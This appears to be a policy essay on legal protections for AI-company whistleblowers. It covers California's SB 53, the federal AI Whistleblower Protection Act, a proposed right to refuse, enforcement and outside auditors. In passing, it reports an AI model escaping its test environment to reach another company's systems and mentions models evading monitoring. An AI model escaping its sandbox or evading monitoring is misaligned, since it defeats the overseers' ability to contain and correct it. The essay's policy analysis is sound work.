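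Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's terms, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Jacob Coxon's Anthropic shares had not vested when he left, whereas OpenAI was threatening to reclaim pay that people had already earned.

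In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism and to set up an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were legal.

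OpenAI and Anthropic have since set up channels for safety concerns, but a company can withdraw a policy or a promise. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so any other AI company could propose similar agreements. A court might refuse to enforce them, but the threat of a lawsuit can silence people even if the company would lose. One federal rule forbids companies to impede anyone from contacting the SEC, including through confidentiality agreements. But it applies only to possible breaches of securities law, and the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the SEC now gives the rule less priority.

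### What California's SB 53 covers

SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further than a company promise by forbidding frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report dangers, or to make contracts that prevent them from reporting. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who reviews a model's test results would qualify, but an engineer who trains the model might not, and an outside contractor would not.

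The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 does not protect someone who tells a customer or a journalist.

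The catastrophic threshold leaves out some serious incidents. After an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, Sayidali and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Under SB 53's danger test, the employee would have needed reason to expect mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and an attack on one company might cause neither.

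Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Directors should therefore eventually see a concern even if no manager passes it on. But a company could test, approve and launch a model between two quarterly updates, so a withdrawal rule still needs a deadline tied to the launch.

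Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible for protection and weakened safeguards critics had sought. The complaint about eligibility seems fair, since an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice a model evading monitoring.

"Illusion" goes too far, though. An employee who reports a breach of SB 53 does not have to show any risk of catastrophe. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so it could be enough to report that a developer skipped a test it had committed to in its framework. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also protects employees outside the safety team who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. These laws mainly leave out employees who see a danger that breaks no law or framework, and who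 either work outside the safety team or cannot show that the danger might be catastrophic.

### What the federal bill would add

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover many of these people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

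The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law protecting federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for decades. Sayidali and colleagues note that it does not require a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold think it would probably exclude fears of highly speculative future harm. A test showing that a new model gives attackers real help would probably meet this standard, but a general fear of extinction probably would not. A well-drafted trigger for the duty would make a similar distinction.

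In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of suggested amendments from AIWI and a think tank, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that the words "failure to appropriately respond" are a weakness in the bill. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost any response as a defence. Gitau and colleagues also fear that employees would have to prove both the danger and that the response was inadequate. The bill reduces this second problem by protecting someone who reasonably believes that the conduct qualifies, even if they are wrong. Still, deleting the words would remove an argument that companies could otherwise spend years litigating.

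An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get their job back with the same seniority, twice their back pay with interest, and damages, including legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

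Double back pay may not cover an AI researcher's losses, because much of their pay may not count towards it. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If an engineer loses a year's work and a court counts only the cash, about $280,000, double back pay comes to $560,000, about the same as the year's total pay. If the shares have tripled in value by the time of the award, the engineer has lost about $1.1 million and recovers half of it as back pay. Other damages might make up the difference, but the case law on unvested shares is unsettled, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity.

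They also propose presuming that any action against an employee within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the company proves otherwise, and protecting foreign staff whose visas depend on their employer. They would also let a court keep the employee in the job while the case continues. Keeping the employee in the job matters most for a check on deployment. A payment two years later compensates the employee, but by then the system has launched and somebody else has been reading the test results.

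### A right to report but not to refuse

The federal bill protects three kinds of act: giving information to the government, helping with an official investigation or legal action, and giving information to someone inside the company who can act on it. It does not mention refusal.

Because of this gap, the bill would protect the report that a withdrawal rule requires, but not the withdrawal itself. An employee asked to approve a launch might email the head of safety about a worrying test result and then decline to sign. The email would be protected, but the company could dismiss the employee and say that it did so because they would not do their job. The employee could still win by showing that the email had contributed to the dismissal, unless the company had strong evidence that it would have dismissed them without the email. The refusal would still give the company a much easier defence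 than it would have against an employee who reported the danger and then signed.

Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment that would close part of the gap by protecting anyone who refuses a directive they reasonably believe would require them to break federal law or a state law on AI. Its wording follows the law for federal employees, and other workers have had similar rights for decades.

| Who | Which refusals the law protects |
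|---|---|
| Federal employees | Refusing an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation |
| Nuclear workers | Refusing to take part in a practice that nuclear safety law forbids, if they have told the employer why it is illegal |
| Truck drivers | Refusing to drive if it would break a federal safety rule, or if a defect makes them reasonably fear serious injury and the employer will not fix it |
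| Employees in California | Refusing to take part in an activity that would break the law |
| Employees in New York | Refusing to take part in an activity they reasonably believe is illegal, or is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| AI staff, under the proposed federal amendment | Refusing a directive they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state law on AI |

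Under the proposed amendment, an employee could safely report a release that was dangerous but legal, and then lose their job for refusing to help with it. The laws for truck drivers and New York employees avoid this imbalance because they also protect refusals based on danger.

The truck drivers' law is the better model for a withdrawal rule because it requires a driver to ask the employer to repair a defect before refusing to drive over it. It also judges the driver's fear by what a reasonable person would conclude. But two teams may argue about a model's test results for weeks, whereas a mechanic can usually settle an argument about brakes within an hour. A rule for AI staff should therefore protect refusals based on a recorded result or a missing test, even if the danger turns out to be smaller than the employee thought.

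State law already gives AI staff more room to refuse than the federal bill would. California's Section 1102.5 protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking state law, and a large developer that breaks its published framework can violate SB 53. So an engineer there who refuses to certify a test that never took place may already have a case. But a California appeals court has read this protection to require a real violation, so an engineer who honestly misread the framework might lose. New York's law, expanded in 2022, protects employees who are reasonably mistaken and covers dangers that are legal. The New York law weakens the argument that such a right would make companies unmanageable, although employees may seldom have used it.

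None of these laws clearly protects a noisy withdrawal. The federal bill would cover only reports to the government or inside the company, so it would not cover an employee who told a customer, such as a hospital, not to rely on a test summary. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if other channels had failed or were futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. That would cover some notices, but it would be safer for the withdrawal rule to name who should receive the notice and for the law to protect employees who send it to them.

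### Waiting for Congress

The federal bill made no progress for more than a year after its introduction. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, listed no action after the bill's referral to a committee on 15 May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried a faster route by submitting nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

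The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June shows the amendment, one of hundreds, "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators could call it up later but had not voted on it. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October. The amendment still needed a vote in the Senate or a place in the final compromise. Neither it nor the original bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

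The Senate has been more willing to protect people who work on military contracts. In May it passed a separate bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), that would widen existing protection against reprisals for defence contractors' staff. If enacted, the bill could help AI employees who object to how their company carries out a Pentagon contract, but not those worried about an ordinary commercial release.

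Congress could also reduce protection. A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*), and the Senate negotiators' draft would reportedly override them too (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on the wording, either could displace SB 53, including its requirement to follow a published framework. An engineer's right to refuse under California's general employment law would then cover much less. A withdrawal rule should therefore not depend entirely on one state's AI law.

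### How often anyone is punished

Protection reduces the risks of obeying a duty, and enforcement penalises people who ignore it. Lawyers and engineers can lose their licences, and in the disciplinary case over Kova Engineering's anchor stools, a regulator acted on a single false signature. But engineering boards mainly discipline licence holders, so they generally can't discipline most in-house engineers, whom the industrial exemption allows to work without a licence.

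Even one well-known case can change how people behave. In 1988 the Illinois Supreme Court suspended a lawyer, James Himmel, for a year because he had not reported another lawyer who kept a client's settlement money. Illinois lawyers already had a duty to report such misconduct but rarely did. After the decision, their reports about each other rose sharply.

In more than twenty years, the SEC has brought very few cases under Part 205, and possibly none, based only on a lawyer's failure to report up the ladder. It has mostly charged lawyers who took part in a fraud themselves. The SEC came close in 2004, when the former general counsel of Electro Scientific Industries agreed to pay $50,000. He had not told the company's audit committee about legal advice that undermined an accounting decision. The events took place in 2002, before Part 205 came into force, so the SEC relied on other rules.

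There may be few cases because lawyers obey the rule, but nobody outside the companies can check. Violations are also hard to prove, because the rule's trigger is worded as a double negative and much of the evidence is confidential legal advice. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so investors cannot sue a lawyer for breaking it. In 2022 Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, argued that the agency had not finished the job Congress gave it after Enron and should set stronger standards for lawyers. More than one body should be able to enforce a rule for AI staff, because a single regulator may have other priorities.

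The SEC has had more success paying people to come forward. Bullock and Arnold report that it has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. A whistleblower can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. But according to Debevoise, awards fell to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. The programme would also be hard to copy for AI, because awards come from fines and a company would not be fined for a dangerous but lawful release.

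### Who could discipline an AI researcher?

Nobody can take away an AI researcher's licence, because there isn't one. A drafter could create a licence or use one of three substitutes.

| Method | Who enforces it | Strongest penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | A public board | Loss of the right to do the work | Needs a new law and a definition of the work |
| Contract term | The employer | Dismissal | The employer may want the employee to break it |
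| Duty on the company | A regulator or court | A large fine, or a blocked launch | Staff may still give in to pressure |
| Voluntary register | A professional body | Removal from the register | People can do the same job without joining |

A contract term is the easiest option to introduce but the least likely to result in discipline for employees who break the rule. If an employee approves a launch that the rule required them to refuse, a company that wanted to launch has no reason to punish them. Contracts are more useful for protecting employees who refuse under the rule. A company could promise not to dismiss them, and they could sue if it broke the promise.

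A voluntary register would probably attract as little interest as the software engineers' exam. It might help if customers or insurers required a registered person to sign the test report. Otherwise, the most careful people would join, and a company in a hurry would ask someone unregistered to sign.

Placing the duty on the company avoids having to decide who counts as an AI developer. It also addresses Mittelstadt's point that employers constrain what individuals can do. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, describes one version, which would require companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. A withdrawal rule could be more specific. It could forbid the company from launching without the required signature and, if someone refuses, from replacing them during the review or punishing them afterwards.

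The penalty has to be large enough to matter to the company. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, including for breaking a published framework. A company with $5 billion in yearly revenue earns that in less than two hours. For retaliation, Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue, which is $50 million for the same company, and individuals up to $10,000. They also want to make deliberate retaliation a crime, so that the managers responsible can't pass the whole penalty on to the company.

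A fine on the company will not always stop an employee from giving in to pressure, as Robert Lund did before the Challenger launch. Disciplining individuals makes sense for the few people whose signatures the rule requires. The law could require the head of testing to be on a public register, and could bar anyone who knowingly certified a test that never happened from holding the post again. Only that role would need a licence, not every developer. New York's rule for lawyers excuses those who make a reasonable inquiry but reach the wrong conclusion. The same safeguard should apply here, because otherwise few sensible people would take the job.

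Other staff should have protection if they refuse, but face no penalty if they don't. Many of them see only part of the evidence, and missing a problem in someone else's results, as a junior engineer might, is much less serious than falsifying a certificate.

### Would outside auditors do better?

Some people would rely on outsiders instead of staff to guard against unsafe deployments. An auditor or regulator can review every major release, whereas a refusal depends on which employees are involved and how brave they are. A regulator answers to elected officials, which removes the objection that unelected staff would have a veto. If the rules forbid outsiders from holding shares in the company, they also have no shares that might lose value when a launch is late.

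American policy has moved in this direction, mostly through voluntary commitments. In June 2026 an executive order asked developers to submit frontier models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Stan reports that the Senate draft would go further and let the government block unsafe models. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what those controls must include.

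Bullock and Arnold reply that insiders will remain a key source of information however good the government's other sources become. The people who helped create a model are often the only ones who know enough to identify its risks. Securities markets have auditors, compulsory disclosure and an experienced regulator, yet the SEC still relies on whistleblowers. Enron's fraud happened even though the company had an auditor. An auditor can carefully check the 40 test reports an AI company provides without learning that the company ran another test and left it out.

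The auditors may need protection themselves. Gitau and colleagues point out that researchers at independent testing organisations often examine a frontier model before its release and could notice a company reporting only its best results. But they work for the testing organisation, so the federal bill might not protect them if the AI company retaliated by cutting off their access to future models or ending its partnership with their employer. The bill would need to cover anyone who has access under a written agreement with the company, as Gitau and colleagues propose.

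It is also unclear whether the bill would protect an employee who tells an auditor about the missing test. An auditor is not a government agency, and a court might not treat one as someone "working for the employer" with authority to investigate. Congress could settle this by adding auditors to the list of recipients. Auditors could then interview the testing staff privately before each launch and ask whether the company had left out any result. If an employee said yes, the auditor would have a reason to withhold approval, and the employee would not have to resign or persuade colleagues to refuse.
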